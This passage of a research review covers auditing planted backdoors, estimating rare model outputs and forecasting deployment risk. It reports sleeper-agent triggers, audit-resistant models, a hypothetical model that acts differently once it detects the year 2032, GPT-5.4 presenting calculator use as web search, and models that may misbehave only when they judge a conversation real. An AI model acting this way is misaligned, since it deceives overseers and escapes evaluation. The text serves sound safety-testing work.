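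None of the 33 models had a hidden trigger, so the results don't show that a backdoor would leave traces on ordinary text. If it did, an auditor could learn the subject of the planted behaviour without activating it, which is not possible for a behaviour that came from broad training. The same worry applies to the very large defection signal in the sleeper agents and, even more, to rank-1 adapters, which confine the whole change to two directions.

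One reply is to plant behaviours more realistically. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning. But the models sometimes learned the intended facts less well, so a trace can disappear partly because the model has learned less.

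*AuditBench* provides further evidence by varying how the behaviours were planted. Some models were trained on documents describing the behaviour, and others on conversations, half of them ordinary. Tools for inspecting a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group of document-trained models, but made almost no difference on the comparable conversation-trained models. One would expect this if the tools relied partly on traces of narrow training, although the two kinds of training also differ in other ways. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues accept that even their harder models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour develops more diffusely.

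If the objection is right, a tool's failures on planted behaviours are better evidence than its successes. A method that can't read a three-digit code from the exact direction that detects it is unlikely to read the code when that direction must first be found in a whole model. But the AuditBench models were trained to resist questioning, which could make them harder to audit by chat than a model that had never learned to hide anything.

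## Behaviours too rare to appear in testing

Developers may release a model without ever having seen a behaviour that arises unplanned on one input in several million, because nobody knows in advance how to trigger it, as someone who plants a backdoor would. The worry about the unstable tail assumes that such a behaviour depends on a component that is just as rarely active, but that assumption may be wrong.

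### One behaviour, two possible mechanisms

Suppose the activation of some component varies between inputs according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It might track how insistent a user sounds. The model misbehaves only when the activation exceeds 5, which has a probability of

$$P(Z > 5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one input in 3.5 million. The behaviour is extremely rare, but the component is active all the time. It also contributes 1 to the average squared size of the activations, so an SAE has a good reason to learn a latent for it.

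Another model might have a dedicated component that is inactive except on one input in 3.5 million, when its activation reaches 5 and causes the same behaviour. Its mean squared activation is 25 divided by 3.5 million, about 140,000 times smaller than in the first model, so representing it would barely reduce an SAE's reconstruction error.

Counting bad outputs can't distinguish the two models. With either one, a tester would need about 10 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. But the components differ on inputs where nothing goes wrong. These are the expected numbers in a sample of a million inputs:

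| Activation above | Common component | Dedicated component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The common component produces many near misses, and the dedicated one produces none. To tell them apart, researchers can identify the component by ablation on an input that causes the behaviour, then measure how active it is on ordinary inputs. Steering wouldn't distinguish them, because pushing either component to 5 would produce the behaviour.

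A rare behaviour could also come from a coincidence. If it requires three independent components to exceed 2.5 standard deviations at once, it occurs on about one input in 4.2 million. Each component gets that high on about one input in 160, so no single component would look unusual.

The mechanism behind the behaviour affects how the risk changes after release. If users become more insistent and the common component's average rises by one standard deviation, the behaviour becomes 110 times as frequent. A dedicated component would become active more often only if the particular inputs that activate it became more common.

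The figure of 3.5 million also depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks similar near the middle but has heavier tails. If the values followed that distribution with the same standard deviation, they would exceed 5 about once in 1,500 inputs.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up an estimation task with known answers. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's top choice for the next token, given the model and a precise rule for generating random inputs. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random input, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the answers by running $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs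 of each kind. A one-in-a-billion token comes up only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough.

They compared two families of methods, both using far fewer inputs. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$ that produces the target more often, then corrects for the alteration. If $p$ is the original distribution and $h(x)$ is 1 when input $x$ produces the target and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ inputs is

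$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the target appears on one input in 10,000 under $p$ and on half of all inputs under $q$, and that every input that produces it has the same weight $p/q$. That weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. With 1,000 inputs from $q$, about 500 produce the target, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million inputs to be as precise. The hard part is finding a suitable $q$, because the estimate will usually be too low if $q$ seldom generates some of the inputs that produce the target.

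Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs through the model, models how the activations vary, and estimates how often they would reach the region where the model outputs the target token. It doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. This version did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

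A better version splits each activation into the part along the target's direction and the remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. If the target occurs only when both parts have unusual values, and each unusual value occurs independently on one input in 1,000, the method correctly estimates a rate of one in a million. The estimate is far too low if the two unusual values always occur together, because the true rate is then one in 1,000, and too high if they never occur together.

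Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that this ranking is less reliable than it seems. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's outputs using the known answers, which nobody would have in real use.

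Parulekar and Liu also found that recombining activations tends to overestimate the smallest probabilities. It was therefore the best method under a measure that penalises underestimates heavily, but not under one that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally. An auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer overestimates.

Their own method splits one rare event into several commoner ones. In the threshold example, the probability of exceeding 5 is

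$$P(Z>2)\,P(Z>3\mid Z>2)\,P(Z>4\mid Z>3)\,P(Z>5\mid Z>4)$$

and the smallest of these factors is about one in 110. The method discards activations below each level, copies the survivors, and varies the copies before moving to the next level. It needs an assumption about how activations are distributed, and settings that assumed normal distributions had a median error about five times as large as those that assumed Student-t distributions. So real activations do seem to have heavy tails.

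*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to replies as the model writes them. The method repeatedly shifts computation to the partial replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event, judged from the model's internal representations. It was more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, so those representations contained some warning of the failures before they happened. Splitting works only if a failure develops through intermediate stages, and a dedicated component that is either inactive or fully active might not provide any.

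### Rare harmful replies from ordinary chat models

Chat models choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

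Another model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these shares. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply because of these mistakes alone. The Olmo result implies a lower error rate, below about one in 50,000 on that model's replies. For behaviours rarer than that, false alarms could still outnumber real cases.

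Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities from fewer samples. They calculated the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had, and steered the model against refusal, which made harmful replies much more common. Reweighting the steered model's replies gave estimates that mostly agreed with the 10,000-sample counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This is the best evidence here that a rare behaviour can depend on a common component. The refusal direction is active on every refused request, and a small sample of prompts is enough to recover it. If the original model's rare harmful replies had been completely different from the steered model's, the estimates would have been too low. But the agreement doesn't prove that the direction causes the rare replies in the unsteered model, because importance sampling can work with any altered model that produces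 the right outputs often enough.

Sampling gives another, simpler reason to doubt that these replies need a rare component. The activations on a fixed prompt are the same in all 10,000 runs. The runs diverge only when the model samples a different token, such as an unlikely opening word, and the rest of the reply may follow from that token. Rarely active components could still contribute later in the reply. Researchers could check by comparing SAE latents on refusals and harmful replies to the same prompt, switching off the latents that differ, and measuring how often they fire on ordinary text.

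For one question about making someone feel inferior, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. The first estimate is too small to check by sampling. A failure that seems practically impossible for one prompt may therefore be far more likely for another with the same meaning.

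### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this variation between prompts to forecast risks at a larger scale. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability $p$ as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, the highest elicitation probabilities still indicate how close the model came to one.

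They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line at the top end:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which then converts back to a probability:

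$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints the first formula with the wrong sign on $b$. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct form.)

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

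| Number of prompts | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

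The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and searched them for a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the test and deployment prompts also came from the same source.

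### When the tail isn't smooth

Extrapolation assumes that the highest scores in deployment follow the straight line fitted to the test scores. A normal distribution violates this assumption because its tail falls off faster than a straight line on this scale. In the threshold example, one input in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through these two points predicts that about one input in 320,000 exceeds 5. This overestimates the behaviour's frequency by a factor of 11, which is safer than underestimating it.

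If a test doesn't include a trigger that appears in deployment, a forecast based on it will underestimate the risk. Suppose one prompt in 100 million contains something that makes the model comply with any request. A test of a million prompts would almost certainly contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Even if the test scores fit a line perfectly, they would describe only the model's behaviour without the trigger. Adding test prompts wouldn't improve the forecast until one of them contained the trigger.

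Schwarzer and Niekum built a small version of this problem. They told a model to keep a password secret and tested it mostly with moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. About 0.3% of the attempts were much stronger, so a test set of 44 usually contained none of these and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecasts based on the test set were too low, as the researchers intended.

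The researchers also tested real prompts, using user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any of these messages would get a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was again too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. No trigger was involved, so the assumption can fail without one.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores follow a line. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But the training data have to include the rare kind of prompt, so the method can't improve the forecast for a trigger nobody has thought of.

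Importance sampling also fails when no search can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton consider an output with one particular SHA-256 hash, a code computed from the output that nobody can work backwards from. No search would find an input that leads to this output, so the estimated probability would be zero, although the true probability isn't. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to fake convincing evidence of the date, but a method that examines the model's internals might still detect that such evidence would change its behaviour.

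The main argument for activation extrapolation, despite its weaker results, is that it might predict behaviours too rare to appear in testing, but this is still mostly a hope. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs. However, the networks were wide and simple, with random weights, so they had learned nothing. An extrapolation based on ordinary activations would also have little evidence to use if the component that detects the date were completely inactive until 2032.

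### Estimates for deployed models

OpenAI has compared forecasts of model behaviour with what models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the rates in real use. Across several GPT-5-series releases, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

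The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Differences between the simulation and the real system seem to explain most of the largest errors. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

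These estimates are direct counts, so they can't measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and the behaviour in the threshold example is 17 times rarer. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They add that even this would miss failures that depend on a new capability or tool if the old conversations don't lead the model to use it.

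Tests can also miss common behaviours. If a model misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, ordinary tests might never reveal it, however often it happened after release. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from both real conversations and simulated deployments. Simulated deployments should therefore be much better at catching such behaviour.

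Outsiders, who can't resample private conversations, can still estimate rare behaviour on prompts they generate themselves. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. By splitting this rare event into stages, they needed as few as 200 prompts. The prompts are strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when that other model changed, so they present the estimates as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in real use. Length also suits the method unusually well, because a reply can be somewhat too long before it is extremely long.
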